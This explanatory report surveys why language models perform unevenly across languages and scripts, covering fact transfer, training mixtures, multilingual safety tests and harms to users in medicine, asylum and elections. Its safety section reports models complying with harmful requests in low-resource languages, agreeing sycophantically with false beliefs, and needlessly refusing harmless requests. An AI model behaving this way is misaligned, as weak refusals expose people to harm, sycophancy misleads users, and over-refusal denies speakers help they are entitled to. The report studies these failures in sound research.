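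Experiments on making models represent different languages more similarly have had mixed results. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, trained translation models to represent the same sentence more similarly across languages, which substantially improved translation for low-resource languages. A comparable method did very little to help language models share facts between English and Arabic.

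### Facts that do not cross scripts

A model may learn about a Serbian monastery from Serbian text and then fail to answer an English question about it. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studies such failures in five models that reason at length before answering. The researchers used two sets of questions about local facts that probably appear online in only one or a few languages, and asked each question in its source language and in others.

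After adjusting for each model's ability, the difficulty of each source language's questions and how well the model could read the language of the question, researchers found that accuracy was 12.1 points higher on one test and 13.3 on the other when the question was written in the same script as its source language. Once they also adjusted for script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages belonged to the same family, or even whether they were the same language.

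Names seem to be part of the problem, because a person's or place's name can look completely different in another script. In a second experiment, the researchers began each model's reasoning with the key name in its original language. Averaged over three models, accuracy rose by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they matched. This closed about a quarter of the unadjusted gap, so most of the gap had other causes.

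They also trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how a name might have changed in translation. Qwen3-30B improved only from 18.1 to 18.9 percent on the first test. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that a large part of the gap can be closed with few resources, but so far the gains are small.

### Two copies of English

Real languages differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of script. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by creating a second copy of English. It had the same words and grammar, and the tokenizer split it in the same places, but every token had a different ID number, so the two copies shared no tokens.

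The researchers then added 2,048 made-up facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language and estimated how much each appearance helped:

accuracy in language A = constant + a × (appearances in A) + b × (appearances in B)

The score is 100 × b ÷ a, where a is how much exposure to a fact in language A helps the model answer in language A, and b is how much exposure to the same fact in language B helps it answer in language A. A score of 100 percent means both help equally, and zero means exposure in language B does not help at all.

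| Training setup | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic, small model | 0.9 |
| English and Arabic, larger model | 5.9 |
| English and Russian, small model | 1.9 |
| Two copies of English, small model | −2.6 |
| Two copies of English, larger model | −1.5 |

The small model had 360 million parameters and the larger one 7 billion. The negative scores are noise around zero, so the models shared essentially nothing between the two copies of English. The copies did not differ in grammar, culture or scarcity, so separate tokens were enough to cause this failure.

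Serbian written in Cyrillic and Latin letters resembles this experiment because the language is the same but most of the tokens differ. Yet commercial models do carry knowledge between scripts, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the Kazakh exam questions. These models are much larger, and the web contains translations, bilingual pages, and shared names and numbers that could help link the two forms. The experiment shows that separate tokens can keep a model from sharing facts between two forms of a language, but it probably overstates how much this happens in the best models.

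Gaber and colleagues also tried several remedies with the small English and Arabic model, which started from a score of 0.9 percent. Mixing Arabic and English words within a text raised the score to 2.2 percent, and training the model to give matching passages similar representations raised it to 2.5 percent. Writing Arabic in Latin letters lowered it to −0.3 percent. The two languages then shared tokens, but those tokens had different meanings in each language.

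The most successful method replaced each Arabic word with an English word of similar meaning while keeping the Arabic word order. A program can reverse the replacement, so users would still read and write ordinary Arabic. The score rose to 12.6 percent, and a similar method for Russian reached 23.3 percent. But the Arabic text needed about 30 percent more tokens, and most facts still did not transfer.

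These results give reason to expect that converting text between scripts will work better within one language. A Serbian word converted from Cyrillic to Latin letters is still the same word, so the model can use what it has already learned about the Latin form.

### Removing facts from Persian text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether real facts transfer between languages. They took a small model trained on English and continued training it on Persian. In one version, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject (such as Albert Einstein) of any of 500 facts. They then asked the model to choose the correct completion of a Persian sentence from five plausible options.

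| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 26.0 |
| sentences about the subjects removed | 32.4 |
| random other sentences removed | 47.2 |
| complete | 46.6 |

The drop from 46.6 to 32.4 percent came from losing the relevant sentences, since removing a similar amount of unrelated text did no harm. Without those sentences, the model kept less than a third of the improvement that the full Persian text had given it over a model with no Persian training.

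The knowledge that transferred from English to Persian was mostly about famous subjects. Of the facts the model got right in English, it also got 41.5 percent of the general ones right in Persian, but only 25.0 percent of those about Persian figures and culture. The median general subject appeared about 196,000 times in the English text, and the median Persian subject appeared 284 times. Adding more English text about famous subjects will not help people who ask about Persian figures and culture.

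The study covers one language and a model with 572 million parameters, and it does not isolate script from the other differences between English and Persian. It is still good evidence for part of Misra and colleagues' claim, because Persian text gave the model knowledge that its English training did not.

### Competition within one model

A model has a fixed number of parameters, and each added language may leave less room for the others. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues estimated its size from a set of 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They describe the prediction error L in each language as:

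L = L₀ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text per language. L₀ is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The exponent φ was 0.11, so adding languages increases the error of a model of a given size. But ψ was −0.04, so adding languages slightly reduces the text needed in each one, because training on one language also improves the model in others.

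According to this formula, a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep the same quality by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much text in total. Training would then take about 3.8 times as much computation. The computation needed to run the finished model would increase much less, since it depends mainly on the model's size. However, the formula assumes that every language contributes an equal amount of text. After the expansion, each language would still need 68 percent as much text as before, which many low-resource languages do not have.

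Script affects how much training on one language helps or harms a model's performance in another. Longpre and colleagues scored this effect for pairs of languages, where zero means no effect and negative scores mean harm. Pairs that shared a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that did not, so a shared script reduced the harm. Urdu and Pashto did badly when paired with any of the other languages.

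Other researchers disagree about how far limited capacity is to blame:

- *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that correct informal spelling, such as "u" for "you". Performance peaked at two or three languages and had fallen by about 40 percent at twelve, even though the total amount of training text grew with each language.
- *ÜberWeb* (2026) examined 13 languages and found that many reported losses came from poor or badly mixed training text, which developers can correct. Carefully selected text in languages other than English remained very effective at under 8 percent of all training tokens.
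- *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) blames both limited capacity and mixtures that give too much weight to low-quality text.
- *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent meanings need only grow with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. The proof does not cover the storage of facts, and the study still found losses in practice.

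The results probably differ because the models and tasks differ. A small model built for one narrow task has little spare capacity, while a large general model may be harmed more by poor-quality text than by languages competing for capacity. The script barrier could also make this competition worse because, as Gaber and colleagues point out, a model that learns the same fact separately in two languages uses capacity to store it twice.

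### Balanced training and regional models

Tiny Aya, a family of small models that Salamanca and colleagues trained on 70 languages, shows what a developer can achieve by aiming for balance among languages. They grouped languages by family and script and gave low-resource languages more weight in the training mixture. For later training on requests and replies, they translated prompts into languages that lacked them. For some of these prompts, three larger models wrote replies, and one of them then combined the best parts of the replies.

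The table compares the general version, Tiny Aya Global, with other models of similar size on school mathematics problems. The last column is the standard deviation across languages, so a lower number means more equal results.

| Model | African languages (%) | All 35 languages (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 39.2 | 52.8 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.6 | 55.4 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3 | 60.9 | 33.6 |
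| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.9 | 62.5 | 26.7 |

Tiny Aya scored almost twice as high as the next-best model in African languages, but its overall average was almost 10 points below that of Qwen3.5-4B. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the average or the worst-served group matters more. On open-ended requests in 66 languages, Tiny Aya had the highest average (86.9) and the smallest spread in scores, so more even performance across languages does not always lower the average.

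Tiny Aya differs from its competitors in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of its success comes from balance across languages. It also does not show that developers can do without real text, because the larger models that wrote the training replies had to learn Hausa and Khmer from such text.

Salamanca and colleagues also made regional versions by training copies on different groups of languages and merging each copy with the general model. In translation from English, the best regional version scored 5.5 points higher than the general one in South Asian languages and 1.7 higher in African languages, on a scale of 0 to 100. Training each copy took less than a day on 16 graphics processors, compared with the 256 processors used to train the base model. But the South Asian version and the version for Europe and the Asia-Pacific both did significantly worse in African languages.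 A service with users in several regions would have to run more than one version and choose the right one for each message.

Developers can also add translated examples of a particular skill to the training data. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) trained models on the same mathematics problems in different numbers of languages. Adding one language to English produced the largest gain. By the study's formula, going from two languages to ten would raise average accuracy only from about 58 to 60 percent. Developers can therefore get most of this benefit without translating every exercise into every language.

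### Translation through English

A service can also translate a question into English, have the model answer it and translate the answer back. This needs no new training, and it raised GPT-4o's score on the romanised maternal health messages by 3 points.

Salamanca and colleagues compared English and local-language versions of questions about everyday life, such as what school cafeterias in Algeria commonly serve. The models they tested were more accurate in English on average, with the largest differences in Africa and South Asia. But the test already included the English versions. A real service would first have to translate the user's question into English, and translation is likely to be worst for the languages where it is most needed.

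Translating a question into English also does not help if the model never learned the answer in English. In Oji and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without the relevant Persian sentences scored 21 percent in English on facts about Persian subjects, about the same as guessing.

### Which gaps look avoidable

Gaps between two scripts of one language look the most avoidable. A developer can convert text to the better-supported script during training, when a message arrives, or both. Conversion is easy for Serbian but harder for Punjabi and romanised Hindi.

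Gaps on general knowledge also look largely avoidable for languages with a moderate amount of text. Claude Fable 5.2 already does almost as well in Yoruba as in English on translated exam questions, so a large gap on these questions isn't inevitable for Yoruba. Avoiding the gaps mainly takes more training and a somewhat larger model. These demands matter most for small models, where better results in Yoruba may mean worse results elsewhere.

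Better design will help less with gaps in local knowledge. A model can answer a question about Nigerian tenancies only if its developer has found text that contains the answer or connected the model to a source that does. Some of this text already exists and only needs to be included. People who know the subject will have to write the rest.

New data is hardest to avoid for the thousands of languages with almost no digital text, and Misra and colleagues are most clearly right about these languages. Shared scripts and related languages can reduce the amount needed, but someone still has to record speakers, write texts and check them. Misra and colleagues do not estimate what this would cost. Money may not be enough, as the Aya project found in Myanmar.

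## Safeguards in different languages

A chatbot protects people equally if it is as likely to keep them from harm in one language as in another. Equal accuracy does not guarantee this. A model that answers exam questions equally well in Swahili and English may still be more likely in Swahili to give dangerous instructions, agree with a false belief about a medicine, or respond badly to someone in crisis. These behaviours depend largely on safety training, which is mostly in English and teaches a model which requests to decline and how to answer others with care.

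A model can also be too cautious. A parent who asks which household medicines could poison a toddler probably wants to lock them away, and a refusal leaves the child less safe. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so researchers need to measure both kinds of error. One summary is selectivity:

selectivity = harmful requests refused (%) − harmless requests refused (%)

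A model that refuses at random has a selectivity of about zero.

### Two kinds of error in low-resource languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested how often three small open models answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in seven languages with a moderate amount of web text, and 43.9 percent in six low-resource languages.

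The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the models refused in four of the low-resource languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless | Gemma-2-9B, harmful | Gemma-2-9B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 86.2 | 1.0 |
| Khmer | 31.1 | 7.0 | 74.3 | 5.4 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | 72.7 | 14.4 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 | 39.8 | 66.6 | 30.4 |

Qwen refused harmless Yoruba requests almost as often as harmful ones, so its refusals inconvenienced Yoruba speakers a lot while giving them little protection. A test that used only harmful requests would miss this and make Yoruba look like the best protected of the six languages on Qwen. Gemma was much better at refusing only harmful requests, but it still refused harmless ones 30 times as often in Yoruba as in Swahili. Both languages use Latin script, so script cannot explain that difference.

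These models date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they are better evidence about models a clinic might run on its own computer than about leading commercial chatbots.

### Why safety training in English may not carry over

Safety training could fail to carry over to another language because a model does not recognise a harmful request in that language, or because it recognises the harm but does not refuse. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) investigated these explanations by examining the internal activity of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used requests in English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

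The researchers averaged a model's activity over harmful English requests and subtracted its average over safe ones. Earlier research had linked the resulting pattern to refusal. They then calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English pattern it contained. A value of 100 percent would mean that the pattern was as strong as in English, and a negative value would mean that the activity moved in the opposite direction.

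For Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language had values between about −8 and 9 percent. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27 percent. Native speakers who read the models' replies also found that Llama's refusals were comparatively better in Swahili.

Oppong and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They did not change the pattern to see whether refusals changed with it. A weak pattern could also mean that the model understood little of the request. This is likely in Amharic, where some replies contained corrupted script. But poor understanding cannot explain every failure, because Mistral complied with one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

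Aziz and colleagues found more direct evidence that models can detect harmful requests without refusing them. A signal they derived from the ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages far better than chance, even where the models rarely refused. The signal was weaker in these languages, so fewer requests reached the level at which the models normally refuse. When they strengthened the signal, the models refused more often.

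The two studies are compatible, since a signal can be much weaker than in English and still be consistently stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. They count against the idea that safety training in English automatically protects everyone. Some earlier research found that refusal works much the same way across languages, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language it tested.

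### Agreement with false beliefs

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, can be dangerous, for example when a user believes that a double dose will cure a child faster. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages, on topics from entertainment to drug use. They gave each model a user's statement and two ready-made replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or declined. They counted a model as sycophantic if it assigned the agreeing reply a higher probability per token.

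The table shows how often this happened, as a percentage. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the usual training on requests and replies.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 nearly absent languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
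| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

Sarvam-M, built for Indian languages, did as well in the low-resource group as in the high-resource one, but much worse in the last group. Its developers' work on some low-resource languages did not protect speakers of others. The models were also no safer on dangerous topics. For Qwen, the gap between the first and last columns was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 points on neutral ones.

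A rate near 50 percent in the last column may reflect confusion more than a tendency to agree, because a model that could not read Khmer at all would choose the agreeing reply about half the time. Confusion alone would not explain the rates above 70 percent that several models reached on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. The models never wrote replies of their own, so the test does not show what a user would have read.

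Shah and colleagues found that safety training tends to be weaker in languages whose words are split into many tokens. They present this correlation as causal evidence, but those languages also tend to have little training text, which could explain the weakness instead.

Scarce training text may not be the only reason a model agrees more readily in some languages than in others. According to *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan's commentary on Anthropic's study of real conversations, Claude challenges people's assumptions more in English and Russian and defers to people more in Arabic, even though Arabic has plenty of text. Part of this difference could come from what people ask about in each language.

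### Newer models and local requests

Translated safety tests can miss local matters, such as a country's own extremist groups. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) therefore created three versions of 200 harmful English requests in up to 60 languages: a translation, a version with local references, and a similar-looking harmless request. Another language model graded the replies. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of harmful requests that a model answered unsafely, so lower is better throughout.

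| Model | English original | Translated | Local | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |

In English-only tests, Olmo looked perfectly safe and Llama looked the least safe of the six models, but after translation Olmo was the least safe. Qwen and GPT-OSS almost never gave an unsafe answer in any version, so even models of moderate size can avoid a large gap in refusals.

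Local references made most models safer on average, but they also exposed different weaknesses. When only the references changed, fewer than half of the requests that failed with at least one type, generic or local, failed with both. A developer who tested only translations would have missed some of these failures.

A model that rarely gives unsafe answers can still give bad advice. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Isa Inuwa-Dutse in which GPT-OSS-20B, the most cautious model in the table, told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. Users who ask about such products mean no harm, so there is no harmful request to refuse, and the model protects them only if it correctly identifies the product as toxic.

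The leading commercial models may do even better, but there is less evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responded safely to a high proportion of harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model. These are overall rates, so they could hide a problem in a single language. None of the multilingual studies described here tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so it is too early to conclude that the gap has closed.

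### Graders and translated requests

Government institutes and agencies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada jointly tested safeguards in ten languages, and people checked the automatic grades. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. On average, 85.1 percent of replies were acceptable for one model and 73.7 percent for the other, and every language was within about 10 to 15 percent of English. But on requests involving private information, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

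The automatic grader disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of replies in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin, but on no more than 5 percent in Swahili. So graders can be unreliable in high-resource languages too. Their most common mistake was to accept a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

Mistakes like this can hide a gap between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10 of 100 requests in English and 25 of 100 in Telugu. If the grader catches all 10 in English but misses 15 in Telugu because they begin with a warning, it will report 10 in each language.

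Graders can also miscount refusals. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi were often indirect, because a blunt refusal would seem impolite. A grader that looks for an explicit "I can't help" could miss them, which would make a model seem less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests than it is. The grader that Aziz and colleagues used made the opposite mistake more often, counting other replies as refusals.

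Translation can also turn a harmful request into a harmless one. The Canadian team that assessed Cantonese noticed that one request to infringe copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A refusal would count as correct under the original label, although it would be unnecessary in Canada.

Many of the requests labelled "harmless" in Neuwinger and colleagues' test may be mislabelled. Safety experts working in 11 languages agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones. A model with perfect judgement might therefore refuse about a third of the requests labelled harmless. GPT-OSS refused 31.8 percent of them, so it may be less overcautious than it appears, if the requests it refused were the mislabelled ones.

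Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found that safeguards are generally weaker in low-resource languages. They also found that most tests still rely on translation and that especially few tests are written for African languages. The evidence that safeguards are weaker in low-resource languages is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much weaker they are. The review covered only publications in English, so it may have missed work by the researchers closest to these languages.

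### Remedies and needless refusals

The obvious remedy is safety training in more languages. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several small models on their own multilingual data in two stages. The models learned first from examples of refusals and helpful answers, then from comparisons between better and worse replies that the models had written. The table gives results before training and after each stage.

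| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 |

The first stage made all three models much safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The second stage reversed most or all of the increase in these refusals for Apertus and Llama, but Olmo still refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. The models improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data. However, all three became worse at school mathematics, and Llama's score fell from 84.0 to 68.5 percent.

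Refusal training can also make ordinary answers worse in ways that an English test would miss. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), the standard version of Llama 8B scored 2.67 out of 5 for correctness in low-resource languages. A version given refusal training in a balanced mix of languages scored 1.71, and one given it only in English scored 1.14. In English, all three scored between 4.3 and 4.5.

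Aziz and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no retraining. They adjusted the model's internal harm signal while it ran, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. The average refusal rate rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent for harmful requests and from 9.8 to 12.7 percent for harmless ones. Selectivity, the gap between the two rates, increased from about 34 to 54.5 points, with no loss on a multilingual knowledge test. Another method using the same data refused over half of the harmless requests. The examples from each language mattered most for Llama, whose selectivity fell when the researchers used examples only from high-resource languages. A clinic could not apply this remedy to a commercial chatbot, because it requires access to the model's internals.

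Developers who improve a model's accuracy in a new language also need to retest its safeguards. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which training on new languages weakened a model's safeguards even though all the training text was harmless. The extra training that greatly improved small models' scores in African languages could have the same side effect, and accuracy tests would not reveal it.

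## What users lose

Suppose a health line uses an AI system to sort written messages by urgency and passes the urgent ones to a nurse. A woman in late pregnancy is bleeding and wants to write to it in romanised Punjabi. The harm to her from the system's lower score in Punjabi depends on what happens next.

### Three kinds of harm

The system may fail to understand a user's non-English message and ask her to write it again, although it understands most English messages the first time. This is a quality-of-service harm, the loss a person suffers when a system works worse for them than for others. She suffers it even if she eventually gets the right help.

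The system may instead classify her message as routine, so the nurse calls someone else. This is an allocative harm, the loss of a benefit, opportunity or right through a decision involving a system.

She may also never write, perhaps because the line accepts only English or because her sister told her it never understands Punjabi. This is an access harm, which means being excluded from a system's benefits because the system is unusable, unaffordable or not worth using in one's language or script.

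The first two terms are well established. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) includes both among its five types of harm, and traces quality-of-service harm to developers who optimise a system for the users they imagine. It also warns that a single case may involve several types. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) divides quality-of-service harm into alienation, extra work and the loss of the service's benefit. Access harm is not one of the five types, but it is worth separating because it calls for different remedies. For example, a nurse who checked every message marked as routine would catch most of the misdirected patients, but the woman would still have to write twice, and someone who never wrote would get no help.

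People who stay away from a service add no errors to its records, so its recorded accuracy can rise when poorly served users leave. Suppose 1,000 Punjabi speakers use the service, half of them writing in Gurmukhi and half in Shahmukhi. The system handles 90 percent of the Gurmukhi messages correctly and 60 percent of the Shahmukhi ones, so its overall accuracy is 75 percent. If everyone who writes in Shahmukhi gives up, the recorded accuracy rises to 90 percent, while the number of people helped falls from 750 to 450. To notice this, the people running the service would have to compare its users with everyone who needs it.

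*Lost in translation* (2026), a Global Voices commentary, suggests that people who ask for an email in Tamil, for example, and get a muddled English draft may decide that AI tools are more trouble than they are worth. That is plausible, but the commentary has no figures on how many people decide this.

### Translated medical instructions

When a child leaves hospital, the parents receive written instructions about medicines, feeding and warning signs. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, tested how safely a machine could translate them. They divided 34 sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections and obtained translations into four languages from professional translators and from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator. Other professionals graded each section without knowing whether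 a person or the machine had translated it. They counted an error as clinically impactful if they expected it to delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

| Language | Script | Machine translations with such an error (%) | Professional translations with such an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Latin | 7 | 7 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 41 | 14 |
| Chinese | Han, Simplified | 52 | 20 |
| Somali | Latin | 92 | 13 |

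In one of the harmful errors that Martos and colleagues describe, the translation said to check the "test tube" instead of a child's nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach. In another, the translation left out a sentence telling the patient to take rescue medicine.

Each language had its own graders, and the Chinese graders may have been stricter than the Spanish ones. Comparing the machine translations with the professional ones helps correct for this, because the same people graded both versions of each section. The machine's error rate matched the professionals' in Spanish and exceeded it by 27 points in Vietnamese, 32 in Chinese and 79 in Somali. Somali uses the Latin script, so an unfamiliar script cannot explain the worst result.

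The hospital could also do less to improve the Somali translations. It adapted the tool to its own documents in the other three languages, but the vendor did not offer that option for Somali. Adaptation might not have helped much, since it improved only the Vietnamese translations.

The tool was a dedicated translation system, which the hospital had preferred to a large language model partly because staff feared that a language model would invent content. Later results for language models are encouraging, at least in Spanish. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) reports that Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of a sample of 100 instructions to be accurate.

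*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions of ChatGPT-4, Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot available in September 2024. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors in the Albanian and Brazilian Portuguese translations from Google Translate and Copilot, but none in ChatGPT-4's translations. Each tool produced only 12 translations, because the study used four short sets of instructions and three languages, the third being Vietnamese. A tool that made a potentially harmful error in one translation out of five would still have about a 7 percent chance of making none in 12.

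Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Google Translate in which accuracy ranged from 94 percent for Spanish to 55 percent for Armenian, with Farsi at 67.5 percent. None of these studies tracked patients after they went home, so they show only how often a translation could cause harm.

### Imperfect translation or none

Comparing machine translation with a professional translator's work makes sense only if the patient would otherwise get a professional translation, and most patients would otherwise get their instructions in English. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 percent of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. Martos and colleagues write that professional translation commonly takes several days, by which time the family has gone home.

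A parent who reads only Spanish is clearly better off with the machine translation, which contained serious errors no more often than a professional translation and was available immediately.

The Somali translation may leave a parent worse off than the English page would. A parent who cannot read the English knows they need help and can ask for an interpreter, but a parent who reads the Somali may act on its mistakes. The danger depends partly on how natural the text sounds. The Somali translations scored 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, so many readers would notice that something was wrong. The Chinese translations scored 3.0, and half of their sections had a serious error. A moderately fluent translation may therefore mislead people more often than one would expect from its error rate.

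Human review would reduce this risk, and US rules already require it for machine-translated medical documents when accuracy is essential. However, a reviewer can approve most Spanish sections quickly but would have to rewrite almost every Somali one, so machine translation saves the least time in Somali, where it works worst.

### Legal decisions and online posts

Unreliable translation can also distort official decisions. For example, if machine translation changes a date in an asylum applicant's written statement, the date may not match what the applicant says in a later interview. The asylum officer may conclude that the applicant is lying and reject the claim. The applicant may never find out why, because they cannot read the officer's translation.

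A content moderation system that works poorly in Burmese may silence people by removing their reports of violence, and endanger others by leaving up threats of violence against them. If a platform publishes only its overall accuracy, or only the number of posts it removes, the public can't tell whether either error is more common in Burmese than in English.

Refugees and migrants commonly rely on translation tools for healthcare, legal matters and work, according to *Building Safer AI for All Languages* by Song, Cho and colleagues (2026), from South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the United Nations Development Programme. They add that Migrasia, an organisation that works with migrants, has linked unreliable output to the exploitation of workers. They give no figures, so it is unclear from their account how often unreliable output leads to harm.

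### Election information

People who speak a high-resource language can also get worse service. In June 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested six chatbot models in English and Spanish (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They asked each model 20 questions about each of ten states in both languages, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask, such as whether one can vote by mail. The other five contained a false or misleading claim. Analysts compared each answer to an ordinary question with a full answer that the researchers had prepared from official sources.

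| Answers | English (%) | Spanish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, accurate and complete | 71 | 55 |
| Ordinary questions, outdated or wrong | 12 | 18 |
| False claims, refuted | 91 | 89 |

All six models gave complete and accurate answers to ordinary questions less often in Spanish than in English. GPT-5.5 had the smallest drop, from 89 to 82 percent, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61 to 38 percent. The choice of chatbot could matter more than the choice of language, since GPT-5.5 did better in Spanish than Muse Spark, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 did in English.

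About 10 points of the 16-point gap between the languages came from answers that were correct but incomplete. Some omitted a deadline. Others did not mention that a voter without the right identification could cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm that the person is eligible to vote. The Spanish answers were no shorter than the English ones, so a reader would have had no obvious sign that anything was missing.

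A voter who misses a deadline because of such an answer loses a right, and the harm could be classified in two ways. The chatbot's poor advice is a quality-of-service harm, and the chatbot took no part in the official's decision to reject the ballot. But the *Playbook* would probably call the harm allocative, because its allocative category includes unequal access to information that people need to participate in society.

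The models may have done worse in Spanish partly because they searched the web less often. On the questions with false claims, one in six Spanish answers cited no sources, compared with about 3 percent of English ones. Only about a third of the answers without sources were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. If less searching is part of the cause, developers could close some of the gap without collecting new Spanish text.

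De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, and they reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces rather than the apps voters use. They also chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which made the questions harder than average. These limits affect the overall scores more than the comparison between languages, because they applied to both languages.

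Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported a similar gap in an earlier test of five models. Inaccurate information appeared in 52 percent of Spanish answers and 43 percent of English ones. In Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, chatbots made more errors about how German elections work when asked in German than in English, so using the country's own language did not get users better information.

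Chatbots sometimes perform worse in English than in other languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audited how chatbots handled news topics in seven languages. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, they failed on 34 percent of questions in French, 39 percent in Italian, 43 percent in English, 48 percent in Spanish and 55 percent in Russian. NewsGuard attributes the poor results in Russian and Chinese to low-quality sources and state-controlled narratives. Both languages have plenty of digital text, so here the quality of the text mattered more than the amount.

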